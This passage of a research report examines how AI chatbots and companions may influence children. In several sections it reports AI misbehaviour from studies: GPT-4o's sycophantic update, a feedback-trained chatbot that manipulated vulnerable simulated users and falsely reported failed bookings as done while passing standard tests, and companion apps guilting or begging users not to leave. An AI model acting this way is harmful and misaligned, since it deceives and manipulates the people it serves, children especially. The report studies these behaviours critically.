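Something similar happened to ChatGPT, even though it is an assistant and its maker judges replies by more than whether the user writes back. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing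 it three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

Among other changes, the update added a reward for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the formula, R gained a term for approval, and the part that penalised flattery counted for less. OpenAI admitted in an earlier statement, reproduced on its user forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

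Before release, the new version did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in an A/B test, where the people who tried it liked it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the new version because users liked it. The company has since said this was the wrong decision and promised to let such doubts block a release.

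This is a company's account of its own mistake, and it gives no figures for how much the ratings contributed compared with the other changes. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought that including thumbs-up data at all was risky. That may go too far, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But the episode is good evidence that a chatbot can pass a test of whether users like it and still be bad for them. OpenAI did not report how minors reacted, but a more agreeable chatbot would not obviously be kinder to a boy who keeps asking whether his grades will be all right.

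### Singling out the users who can be exploited

Most people would presumably give a chatbot a low rating for encouraging a drug habit, but a few would give it a high one. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the majority's ratings protect those few when a chatbot is trained on user feedback, and found that they can fail to.

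The researchers took a small chatbot that had already been through safety training and repeatedly retrained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist, and users described a temptation such as drugs, theft or violence. Most users rewarded sound advice. The researchers made 2% of them "gameable", meaning that they came across as gullible or over-dependent on the therapist and gave a thumbs-up when it encouraged the harmful habit. After training, the chatbot encouraged the habit in these users and still gave the rest proper advice. It identified the gameable users from cues in the conversation, even when their descriptions no longer mentioned gullibility.

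In another setting, the chatbot had to book a ticket with a tool that failed. It learned to tell users that the booking had gone through, because they gave it bad ratings when it told them the booking had failed. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful under the same training.

The obvious fixes worked poorly. Mixing in examples of safe behaviour, up to three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, although it improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations before training helped in some settings. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk people out of their trips instead. The version that exploited only 2% of users scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, so an outsider using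 those tests would not have detected the exploitation.

No real children or adults took part in the experiment. Williams and colleagues wrote the rules under which some simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, and they concede that parts of the set-up are unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of training can produce a chatbot that treats a small group of users differently, but not how often real products do so. Testing this on real people would be expensive and, in some of these settings, plainly unethical.

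The result is still a reason to worry about children in particular. On a service used mostly by adults, children are a minority, and they can be recognised when they mention homework or a teacher. Suppose eight-year-olds rate a character higher when it begs them to stay for one more story, and adults don't. Training on ratings could then produce a character that begs children but not adults, and the company's average figures would hardly change. Williams and colleagues did not test this, but it follows the same pattern as the case they tested.

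### What companions do when someone says goodbye

The interests of a company and a user diverge most visibly when the user wants to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first measured how often people say goodbye to a chatbot instead of just closing the app. Across three sets of conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell. More than half of the longest conversations did, so the most engaged users were also the most likely to say goodbye.

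The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and say goodbye, 200 times per app. They call these "real farewells" in their summary, but the user was simulated. Two coders looked for emotional manipulation in each reply to the goodbye. On five of the apps, they found it in 37.4% of 1,000 replies. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Most often, the companion complained that the user was leaving too soon. In other replies, it claimed to need the user or described grabbing them by the arm. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, and none of its 200 replies was manipulative.

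De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 American adults (average age 42) chat with a companion for fifteen minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered either politely or with one of five manipulative lines, and participants were then free to leave. In a later experiment, 1,137 other adults read one of these endings and rated, out of 100, how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

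| Companion's answer to the goodbye | Messages the user sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral or polite | 0.23 | 46 |
| There is one more thing it wants to say | 3.60 | 43 |
| It grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 74 |
| It demands an answer first | 1.46 | 60 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 48 |
| It needs the user and begs them to stay | 0.93 | 70 |

Every tactic kept people in the conversation longer than a polite goodbye did. The most effective one, hinting at one more thing to say, kept them for about 98 seconds instead of 16, which is six times as long but only 82 seconds more. Many of the extra messages were attempts to leave. In the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read closely, three quarters of users repeated that they were leaving, and over 40% answered politely, some reassuring the chatbot that it had been good company.

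People stayed because the hint made them curious or because the more overbearing lines made them angry enough to answer back, not because they were enjoying themselves. In a further experiment with 1,160 adults, the hint worked as well after five minutes as after fifteen. Eighty seconds a night is trivial for a bedtime conversation, but the experiments tested only a single goodbye, and De Freitas and colleagues say that nobody yet knows what months of this would do. They also name adolescents as a group to study next.

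De Freitas presented a newer version of the work in August 2026. A summary in HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026) gives the share of manipulative farewells as "over one-third" and reports that people are less likely to stay in the conversation out of curiosity if they perceive a manipulative intent. Adults therefore have some defence if they notice the manipulation.

Interviews suggest that the behaviour extends beyond goodbyes. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. Most also shared parts of their chat logs. Companions coaxed them into further conversation, claimed to need their care and pushed the relationship forward faster than they wanted. One threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up. The study can't show how common this is, because it had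 few participants and the researchers found some of them through their online posts about their companions. But the logs confirm that commercial products do produce such messages.

### Is engagement always a bad target?

People come back to things that are useful. A homework helper that explains fractions clearly will get more visits than one that muddles them, so return visits give a company useful information about quality. Some published results support this. At Chai, replies that people didn't reject were better for retention than replies that kept them talking. At Meta, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8% over seven versions, and wrongful refusals of harmless requests from users fell from over 20% to under 5%. These changes are not manipulative. But a return visit looks the same in the logs whether a child came back because the help was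 good or because she felt guilty about leaving a character on its own.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes the goal of ChatGPT as helping people "explore ideas, make decisions, or envision possibilities". The company's list of what it rewards in training includes correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the replies, but not time spent. However, OpenAI says it also looks at "usage patterns" in A/B tests, without explaining which patterns count in a version's favour. A company could therefore choose versions that lengthen sessions without intending to.

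The quitting scores only partly support another defence, that the market punishes pushy chatbots. Begging and grabbing made people much keener to quit, but hinting at one more thing to say did not, and it was the most effective tactic. A company that tracked both effectiveness and quitting scores would have good reason to drop the begging and keep the hint. The people who pay for a child's subscription may also never see the conversation.

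None of these researchers recruited minors. Chai's and Meta's tests may have included some, but neither company reported results by age. The training loop should work the same way with children, because it adapts a chatbot to whatever its users respond to. But the experiments with adults can't establish how large the effect on a child would be.

It is also uncertain how many products are trained for engagement. Chai trained on engagement in 2023, and Meta did so for its characters through at least April 2025. OpenAI has confirmed that the ChatGPT update it withdrew was trained with a reward based on users' ratings. Engagement training at Character.AI, Replika, Talkie and PolyBuzz is an inference from their characters' behaviour and from their sources of income, which are subscriptions, in-app purchases and, in some cases, adverts. Nie and colleagues call the methods of Character.AI and Replika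 opaque.

It is reasonable to infer that optimising for engagement makes chatbots' goodbyes clingy, but there are other explanations. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the clinginess comes from training, the developers' instructions or an unnoticed side effect. On three of the apps they also picked popular characters, and a character written as a jealous boyfriend will object to being left whatever the company rewards in training. Chai has the best-documented engagement training of the five apps. It had rewarded replies for keeping people talking two years before the audit, yet it had the lowest rate of manipulative goodbyes.

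## Are children easier to influence than adults?

Whether children are easier to influence than adults depends on their age and on the kind of influence. Children under ten have gone along with robots that adults ignored, but adults trust voice assistants more than small children do. Children also know less about selling than adults do, though teenagers who spot an advert may like the product just as much as those who don't. Adults tend to stay a little longer when a companion chatbot responds to their goodbye by hinting that it has one more thing to say, but we can't assume that a ten-year-old would stay longer still.

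### What children know about persuasion

Persuasion knowledge is a person's understanding that someone is trying to persuade them, why, and by what means. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) proposes that people develop this knowledge and use it to cope with persuasion and to revise their opinions of both the product and the seller. A shopper who notices that an assistant praises every coat she tries on can discount the praise. She may also think less of the shop, or decide she likes the coat anyway.

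This knowledge is called advertising literacy when it is applied to adverts. *Testing the Effectiveness of a Disclosure in Activating Children's Advertising Literacy* divides it into a conceptual part, such as understanding that an advert exists to sell something, and an attitudinal part, a general dislike of adverts and scepticism towards them. Both grow gradually, partly because children get better at seeing other people's points of view and partly because they get more practice as consumers.

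Research on television suggests rough ages at which children come to understand advertising. Most can tell an advert from a programme by about five, often because the advert is shorter or funnier. By about eight, most understand that its purpose is to sell. From about ten, they start to understand particular tactics, such as why a footballer appears in an advert for crisps, though many still have gaps at twelve. These ages are averages and depend on the test. A six-year-old who can't explain selling in words may still point to the right picture.

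Children also learn about persuasion by trying to persuade others. According to notes from the University of Oregon, the ability to take other people's perspectives improves sharply between the ages of six and nine, and children get better at withholding information, misleading people and being deliberately vague. They also find more ways to refuse requests from parents and friends. An eight-year-old who has worked out which arguments persuade her mother already knows a fair amount about persuasion, even if she has never thought about why cereal adverts use cartoon characters.

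### Why recognising an advert may not protect a child

Children who understand advertising are not necessarily less affected by it. *Advertising and Young People's Critical Reasoning Abilities*, a systematic review, found seven studies that tested whether understanding an advert changed how much young people liked the product. In five of them it made no difference. Six of the seven raised some concern about bias. The exception, a study of 13- to 18-year-olds, found that recognising the commercial intent had no effect on attitudes to the brand, whether or not the brand was familiar.

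The two studies that found some protection covered children aged 7 to 14. One used online pop-up adverts. The other advertised a snack, and understanding helped only the children who already knew that the snack was unhealthy. This makes sense, because knowing that a company wants to sell you something gives you a reason to doubt its claims without giving you a reason to dislike the product.

Children may also know about advertising but fail to think of it when they see an advert. *Strengthening Children's Advertising Defenses* attributes this to the emotional nature of modern advertising and children's immature cognitive abilities. A boy laughing at a video has to interrupt his enjoyment, remember that someone paid for the video and adjust his opinion. A reminder can help, since earlier research found that warning people about an advert's purpose beforehand reduced its effect.

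A child can also recognise an advert but miss its purpose. In *Disclosing Influencer Marketing on YouTube to Children*, children watched a sponsored video featuring a brand of fish sticks and answered questions on a scale from 1 (certainly not) to 6 (certainly). They averaged 4.11, a little above "yes, maybe", when asked whether the video contained advertising or had a sponsor. When asked whether its makers wanted people to buy the fish sticks, they averaged 3.08, close to "no, maybe".

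### Adverts inside a conversation

A television advert has a beginning and an end, and usually its own music and characters. A sponsored video has fewer signs that it is advertising, because a presenter the child likes may mention a product halfway through a story. A chatbot conversation may have none. Suppose the chatbot suggests a bracelet kit to the twelve-year-old who wanted a present for Maya. The suggestion answers her question, fits her pocket money and sounds just like the help she had with fractions. The wording could be the same if the kit's maker had paid for the recommendation.

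Thousands of children see the same television advert, and a friend or an older brother may make fun of it, but nobody else sees the reply a chatbot gives one child, so she would have less to compare it with. Adults are not clearly harder to influence, since they often fail to notice when a chatbot steers them towards sponsored products.

Advertising literacy is even less useful when a chatbot promotes only itself. A child who has learned that adverts sell things may not know that a company could benefit when a chatbot character acts sad about her leaving. Some adults suspect this purpose, but she can do so only if she knows it is possible.

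### Do children follow robots that adults ignore?

The best-known evidence that machines influence children more than they influence adults comes from a test of peer pressure. In 1951 the psychologist Solomon Asch asked male college students to say which of three lines matched a fourth. The answer was obvious, but the other people in the room were working for Asch and sometimes all gave the same wrong answer. The students went along with them in 32% of those trials.

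In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) replaced the other people with three Nao robots, each 58 cm tall. The robots looked at the screen, blinked, answered aloud in different voices and occasionally turned to look at the participant, who always answered last. In 12 of the 18 trials, all three robots gave the same wrong answer.

Sixty adults aged 18 to 69 did the task, 20 alone, 20 with three other people and 20 with the three robots. Adults were less accurate with other people than alone, and 83% of their mistakes matched the answer those people gave. The robots had no detectable effect. The researchers then tested 43 children aged 7 to 9 at a primary school in Plymouth, 21 alone and 22 with the robots. According to the University of Plymouth, the children tested alone scored 87% and those tested with the robots scored 75%. When the robots were wrong, 74%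 of the children's mistakes matched theirs, whereas random guessing between the two wrong lines would have produced about half. The children were no less accurate when the robots answered correctly, so the robots were probably not just distracting them.

This is good evidence that young children sometimes follow robots into obvious mistakes, but weaker evidence of a difference between children and adults. Vollmer and colleagues analysed the two age groups as separate experiments, and 20 adults are too few to rule out a small effect. They had no group of children working with other children, so it is unclear whether robots were more persuasive than classmates would have been. The robots were also far smaller than the adults, who might be more influenced by larger ones. The children may have been deferring to the adult who brought in the robots and treated them as participants. Vollmer and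 colleagues accept this possibility but argue that it would still be peer pressure, passed on from a robot's owner. The same argument applies to commercial chatbots, which also have owners.

Later work suggests that adults are less resistant than they had seemed. Qin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Adults still can't resist*, found that a single robot in a group with people did contribute to conformity. A robot that disagreed with the group and gave the right answer helped participants to resist, though less than a person did. *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (2025) describes the research on conformity to robots as inconsistent, and suggests that age, the type of task and how ambiguous the answers are may all matter. Whether a video game is fun is much more ambiguous than the length of a line, so adults' resistance in Asch's task may be a poor guide to their resistance to recommendations.

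### Whom do young children believe?

Children learn most facts from other people, so psychologists often test trust by giving a child two sources and asking which one she believes. *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants* (Haber, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used this method over video calls with 310 American children aged 4 to 6. An experimenter asked questions such as how fish breathe underwater, then read out one answer from a voice assistant (Alexa, Siri or Google) and another from a person. The person was "a child like you" for 143 of the children and a teacher for the other 167.

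One answer in each pair was a real explanation, for instance that fish take in water through their gills. The other was circular, for instance that fish breathe under the water and don't live on land. Children preferred the assistant to both the other child and the teacher. They usually paid attention to the quality of a teacher's explanation but much less to the quality of the assistant's, so they may not notice when a chatbot gives a bad answer.

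The comparison was tilted in the assistant's favour, however, because Haber and colleagues used the assistant each child knew best, while the teacher was only a picture of someone who supposedly taught at the child's school. Six-year-olds preferred the teacher more than four-year-olds did, perhaps because they had spent more time with real teachers. The experiment didn't include the children's own parents as an option, so it can't show whether a child would believe Alexa over a parent.

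Adults trusted a smart speaker more than children did in a study by Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), *3- to 6-Year-Old Children’s Epistemic Trust in Intelligent Voice Assistants*. They showed 90 Chinese children aged 4 to 6 and 30 adults videos of a smart speaker and a woman. The speaker and the woman gave conflicting names for invented objects, or conflicting advice about the customs of an invented people. Children and adults generally preferred the speaker, adults more than children and 6-year-olds more than 4-year-olds. Adults' willingness to ask the speaker was 0.93 standard deviations higher than the 4-year-olds' and 0.54 higher than the 6-year-olds', which are fairly large gaps.

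In a second experiment, with 90 children aged 3 to 5 and 30 more adults, Li and colleagues varied which source was accurate. The preference for the speaker disappeared when it gave wrong answers, although 3-year-olds were less sensitive to its errors. So most preschoolers can lose trust in a machine that makes mistakes if they recognise the mistakes, but children often can't do so when they ask a question such as why it rains.

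Children also distinguish between kinds of question. Li and colleagues found that they were more willing to ask the speaker about objects than about customs. *Children's Trust in and Learning From Voice Assistants* compared 40 children aged 4 and 5 with 40 aged 7 and 8. The older children were more inclined to ask a voice assistant for facts and to ask a person for personal information. This is sensible, since a voice assistant can presumably name the capital of Peru but not a child's cousin. But these experiments used simple assistants that answer one question at a time, and children may make less of a distinction with a companion chatbot that remembers personal details.

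### Teenagers and machines that sound certain

Adolescents might fall between the children who followed the Nao robots and the adults who didn't. In *Sense and Sensibility*, González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2025) had 40 Swedish high-school students, aged 17.7 on average, discuss eight true-or-false statements about electric circuits with a robot. Their teachers had already covered the theory. The robot argued for the right answer on six statements and the wrong answer on two. Three quarters of the students did better than their knowledge would predict when the robot was right, and worse when it was wrong.

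The researchers also varied how confident the robot seemed by changing its words, voice and face. Students ended up agreeing with it in 94.4% of cases when it seemed certain, 82.6% when it seemed neutral and 71.4% when it seemed uncertain. Agreement often meant reaching the correct answer, because the robot was right every time it sounded certain or uncertain. More worryingly, students with more experience of large language models were more likely to follow the robot, particularly on the two easy questions it got wrong.

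*Persuasion, pride and prejudice* (2026) reports an earlier experiment by the same researchers, in which a robot defended a wrong solution to a geometry problem. All 22 secondary students had already produced evidence for the right solution. Three gave way at once, eleven gave way after a debate and eight held out. The robot argued in a neutral manner, so it talked half the group round without flattery or displays of emotion. But neither experiment included adults, and many adults might also give way to a fluent robot in an argument about geometry.

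Younger teenagers may also have a different idea from older ones of what makes a chatbot trustworthy. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha et al., 2026), 115 students aged 8 to 18 built chatbots in workshops, choosing each one's personality and using sliders to set how confident, open, formal and assertive it would be. Students aged 10 to 13 set confidence higher than those aged 14 to 18. Some of the younger students deliberately made chatbots that gave wrong answers and still called them trustworthy, because the chatbots did what the students had built them to do. Older students were more likely to think that a trustworthy chatbot should be open about its limits.

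The younger children's standard is reasonable for a simple appliance, but it leaves out whose purpose the machine serves. By that standard, a chatbot that reliably sold toys for its maker would be trustworthy. The comparison is tentative, though, because it involved only 24 younger and 15 older students, and the two groups attended different workshops. Ozturk and colleagues also cite earlier work in which school-age children were more sceptical than adults of robots that made mistakes, and grew more sceptical with age.

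### "I've got your back no matter what happens"

Much of an AI companion's influence could come from its manner rather than its arguments. *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) tested this with 284 American parent-child pairs, with children aged 11 to 15. Each participant read two short transcripts in which a student tells a chatbot that classmates ignored her ideas for a group project.

In the relational transcript, the chatbot talks like a friend, telling the user that it cares, is proud of her and has her back. In the transparent transcript, it mentions that AI doesn't have feelings and refers to what many students experience or what research shows. Both encourage her to talk to the group again, and they are almost the same length (175 and 179 words). The children rated each chatbot from 1 to 5.

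| Children's rating | Relational | Transparent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.79 |
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.73 |
| Likeable | 4.38 | 3.77 | 0.61 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.41 |
| Can be trusted | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.31 |

The effect on closeness is the most convincing. With other factors set aside, style accounted for about 25% of the variation in closeness ratings and about 2% of the variation in trust ratings. Kim and colleagues also don't list trust among the effects that held up when they controlled for factors such as how often a child used ChatGPT.

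Children may have found the relational chatbot a little more helpful, although Kim and colleagues conclude that they found both styles similarly helpful. The gap in average helpfulness ratings was larger than the gap in trust, but it narrowly missed statistical significance, while the gap in trust was significant. A company that dropped the friendly talk might therefore make its chatbot seem slightly less helpful to children.

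After reading both transcripts, 66.8% of the children preferred the relational chatbot (the one that said it cared), 13.8% preferred the transparent one and 19.4% liked both equally, excluding 31 children who wanted neither or weren't sure. Parents were more cautious, with 53.4% preferring the relational style and 28.8% the transparent one. This comparison doesn't measure who is easier to influence, because parents were thinking about what would suit their child, and the analysis left out parents' own ratings of trust and closeness.

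Children who preferred the relational chatbot had poorer family relationships than those who preferred the transparent one, scoring 46.6 against 51.9 on a scale where 50 is average and the standard deviation is 10. Their friendships were poorer than those of children who liked both chatbots. They also reported more stress (55.8 against 51.6) and more anxiety (51.3 against 44.9), though the difference in stress was only marginally significant after the researchers added controls. They did not differ clearly in depression.

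Children who preferred the relational style had close to average anxiety, while the roughly 35 who preferred the transparent style were unusually calm, so the anxiety results don't show that warm chatbots appeal especially to troubled children. Two thirds of the children preferred the relational style, and a group that large is bound to consist mostly of fairly ordinary children. The study can't show whether poor relationships make children like such chatbots, whether using the chatbots harms their relationships, or whether something else explains both. More than half of these children had already used a companion app.

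Participants in the study read somebody else's conversations and didn't chat with either chatbot themselves. This is a reasonable way to compare first impressions, and it ensures that every child sees the same words. But it doesn't show whether a child would tell the relational chatbot more, follow its advice or return the next evening. The transcripts also differ in tone, not only in honesty about feelings. The transparent chatbot is rather stiff, but a chatbot could say that it has no feelings and still be pleasant to talk to.

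### What a fair comparison would need

To find out whether children are easier to influence, researchers would need to measure how far the same chatbot moves each age group:

Extra influence on children = (children with persuasion − children without) − (adults with persuasion − adults without)

In a hypothetical example, 40% of ten-year-olds choose a certain game when a chatbot describes it neutrally, and 60% choose it when the chatbot promotes it. Among adults, the shares are 15% and 35%. Children choose the game more often, perhaps because they like it more, but the promotion raised both groups' shares by 20 percentage points, so it influenced children no more than adults.

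Vollmer and colleagues measured all four quantities, but with robots that only named lines. Live experiments with language models have studied one side at a time. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba (2025) had 480 Japanese crowdworkers chat about healthy eating with a chatbot that ran on GPT-4.1 and tried to persuade them. For some, a second chatbot called Yuu joined the conversation, at first as a fellow sceptic. People changed their attitudes more when Yuu began agreeing with the argument, and most when they had also made small talk with it beforehand. So a machine can exert something like peer pressure on adults after all, at least when it acts as a companion in the conversation and the question has no obvious answer.

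Ozturk and colleagues compared younger and older students who were using live language models, but they studied how the students designed chatbots, and no adults took part. In *Beyond algorithms*, an article for UNICEF's research office, Vosloo and Aptel (2025) describe an unauthorised experiment on Reddit in which AI-written comments were three to six times as persuasive as people's. They point out that the experiment did not involve children.

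None of these experiments gave children and adults the same live conversation with a language model and measured how much it influenced each group. Experiments with adults can therefore identify tactics worth testing on thirteen-year-olds, but these studies don't show how much larger or smaller the effects would be at that age. There is more reason to expect a larger effect in children under ten when several machines agree, because Vollmer and colleagues observed one. When a single voice assistant gave facts, however, the adults in Li and colleagues' experiment trusted it more than the children did.

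## Does talking to AI change children's tastes?

Nobody seems to have measured children's tastes before they began using a chatbot and again months later, then compared them with similar children who had not used one, so there is no direct answer. But there is plenty of evidence on how adverts, packaging and cartoon characters change what children like, and since 2025 researchers have run large experiments on how chatbots change what adults think and choose. This evidence makes it likely that chatbots shift some of children's tastes, though often only slightly or briefly. The clearest change so far, found in adults, is in whom they want to talk to.

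### How far older kinds of marketing move children

In a 2007 experiment, Thomas Robinson and colleagues gave 63 American children aged 3 to 5 pairs of identical foods, one in a McDonald's wrapper and the other in a plain one. The children tended to say that the food in the McDonald's wrapper tasted better. Elliott (2014) suggests that for preschoolers the packaging may matter more than the brand on it.

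Later research has mostly had similar results. *Association of Food and Nonalcoholic Beverage Marketing* (Boyland, McGale and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 96 studies of how food marketing affects people aged 0 to 19. The randomised trials compared marketing with weaker marketing, less marketing or none.

| What the trials measured | Trials | Effect of the marketing | Certainty of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
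| How much children ate | 30 | 0.20 standard deviations more | Moderate |
| Whether they chose the marketed food | 22 | Odds 1.97 times as high | Moderate |
| How much they liked it | 8 | 0.38 standard deviations more | Very low |
| Whether they asked a parent for it | 5 | More requests (no pooled size) | Moderate |

If half of a group of children would pick a snack without the marketing, multiplying the odds by 1.97 means that about two thirds pick it with the marketing. Liking is the closest of these outcomes to what people usually mean by taste, but the evidence for an effect on liking is the weakest. Boyland and colleagues found no sign that the effects on eating and choosing depended on the children's average age, which ranged from about 4 to 12 or 13.

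The review *Environmental Determinants of Pediatric Obesity* notes that much of this evidence covers only short-term effects. For example, Ponce-Blandón, Pabón-Carrasco and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Advertising on Food Consumption Preferences in Children*, tested 421 Spanish children aged 4 to 6 with four pairs of similar products. In three of the pairs, children who had seen the adverts preferred the advertised product. A preference shown just after an advert may fade within days.

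Letters to Father Christmas are a more natural test, because children write them some time after seeing the adverts. For *Dear Santa*, Pine and Nash collected letters from 99 English children aged 3 to 6 in 1999 and recorded nearly 50 hours of commercial children's television from the preceding weeks. Children who watched more television asked for more branded toys, but viewing accounted for only about 4% of the variation. None of the letters mentioned 152 of the 175 products and toy brands advertised. Twelve children asked for a baby doll without naming a brand, after broadcasters had shown 168 adverts for 19 different baby dolls. Pine and Nash suggest that these adverts made children want a doll without making them remember the brand.

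Nineteen children in Sweden, which bans toy adverts aimed at children, asked for fewer things than English children of a similar age. The Swedish children all came from one preschool, and Sweden differs from England in many other ways. A later study of 98 children aged 6 to 8, *The relationship between television advertising, children's viewing and their requests*, again found that children who watched more television asked for more advertised goods.

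An earlier experiment by Robinson, Saphir and colleagues (2001), *Effects of reducing television viewing on children's requests for toys*, came closer to showing cause and effect. Pupils aged about 9 at one of two American primary schools, chosen at random, had six months of lessons on cutting down on television and video games. Afterwards, the odds that these children reported asking for a toy they had seen on television were 71% lower than at the other school, but parents reported no difference. The children may have known which answer the researchers hoped for, and with only one school in each group, any other difference between the schools could explain the result.

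### Suggesting the same thing week after week

A chatbot that talks to a child every evening can mention the same game or band many times. The best test of this kind of repetition concerns politics. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot app and gave 3,160 registered American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version that slipped in arguments against their own view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally.

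Their views moved by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group's views moved by 0.36, about ten times as much, after one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued the point. The hidden campaign had little effect partly because basic income seldom came up. After five weeks only a third of the group had encountered the topic, and 40% never did, although the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. Even if the whole effect fell on the 60% who did encounter it, their views would have moved by only about 0.06 standard deviations.

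This is fairly reassuring about subtle nudges from an assistant, but less so about a companion character, which can bring up a game at any time. Games also come up more often in conversations with ten-year-olds than basic income does with adults. And Velez and colleagues' chatbot argued against opinions people already held, whereas a child who has never heard of a game has no opinion to defend.

The effects of AI persuasion take time to fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of a conversation's immediate effect on British adults remained after a month. Over shorter periods, an effect may not fade at all, and a lasting effect can be a good one. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a conversation meant to make 400 participants more aware that they might be wrong had lost none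 of its effect after two weeks.

These results show that a chatbot can change people's minds and that much of the change wears off. We can't infer from them how long a new taste would last, because tastes and political opinions persist for different reasons. A voter rarely acts on an opinion about basic income, but a girl who tries chess because a chatbot suggested it may improve, join a club and make friends there, and by then her interest hardly depends on the conversation. Her wish for a particular toy might be gone in a week, but that may be long enough for her to get it as a birthday present.

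### Offering a narrower choice

A child who asks a search engine for a good fantasy book gets pages of results, but a chatbot may name three books. If those books are nearly always famous, she will hear of fewer authors. There is reason to expect chatbots to favor famous books, because language models learn from text in which popular names appear more often.

*The Popular Get More Popular* (Monaco, Lenti and Pierri, 2026) collected 19,200 answers from three commercial AI systems to Italian shoppers' questions about sport, fashion and beauty, insurance and travel. Brands in the most popular fifth appeared 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. Letting the systems search the web barely changed this pattern. Adding a short description of the buyer weakened it a little, so a chatbot that remembers a child's hobbies might favour popular brands slightly less.

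Popular brands may be popular because they are good. To separate the effect of the name from that of the product, Monaco and colleagues changed only the brand and product names on a product page. Among five pages, it ranked 3.21 on average with its real names and 3.65 with invented ones, less than half a place lower. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found a far stronger effect when models chose between one real brand, such as the skincare maker CeraVe, and nine invented ones with the same description. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials. This exaggerates the problem, since a careful shopper might also choose the only brand she recognized.

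The bias can also be cultural. Monaco and colleagues cite research in which models from the United States, Europe and China tended to favour brands from their own region, though telling the model where the user lived could correct this. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) reports that repeated requests can produce different brands, so a child who asks twice may see more of them.

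In *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025), 348 participants browsed catalogues of 150 items, such as films, books and podcasts, and saved 10 to 15 that they wanted. AI agents choosing on their behalf made less distinctive and less varied choices than the participants did. The participants' own choices were already less distinctive than a random selection, so people drift towards popular items even without AI.

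How much recommendations make people's choices alike also depends on how the software works. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) used Amazon data to simulate ordinary shopping recommenders, not chatbots. Some designs more than doubled the similarity between users' purchases as everyone adopted them, while another barely changed it.

None of this research measured whether anyone's tastes had narrowed. An agent can pick a dull film for someone whose own taste is still unusual. A fair assessment would also compare AI with the ways a child would otherwise find books, such as copying a classmate, picking something from the front table of a shop or following a video, which also favour popular things.

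### Approving whatever the child already likes

A chatbot could plausibly prolong a child's interests by always responding to them with enthusiasm, but the nearest evidence comes from adults' use of AI to write about their opinions. If a girl tells a chatbot that she loves horse stories, it will probably say that they are wonderful. Her friends may agree, but they also get bored and tease her, which may be part of how children move on from one taste to the next.

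In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 2,939 people wrote paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI. Readers who didn't know which paragraphs involved AI thought the writers were more opinionated and more positive when AI had helped. The writers objected to many of these distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted text after learning about them. Models can also slant a text without being asked. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) describes a model that shifted social media posts towards supporting one side of a contested issue when asked only to draft or improve them.

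*Reactive Writers* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which people who wrote with a biased assistant later shifted their own attitudes. A child who lets a chatbot polish a school essay on her favourite band might therefore become a slightly keener fan. But the assistants in those experiments were designed to favour one side, and the experiments did not test whether an assistant that simply agrees with the writer makes an existing taste stronger or longer-lasting.

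### Following a favourite character

Children often form one-sided attachments to characters, which psychologists call parasocial relationships. Food companies have used these attachments for decades. *The impact on dietary outcomes of licensed and brand equity characters* (Packer, Russell and colleagues, 2022) pooled five experiments and found that children rated the taste of unhealthy foods 0.27 standard deviations higher when there was a character on the packet.

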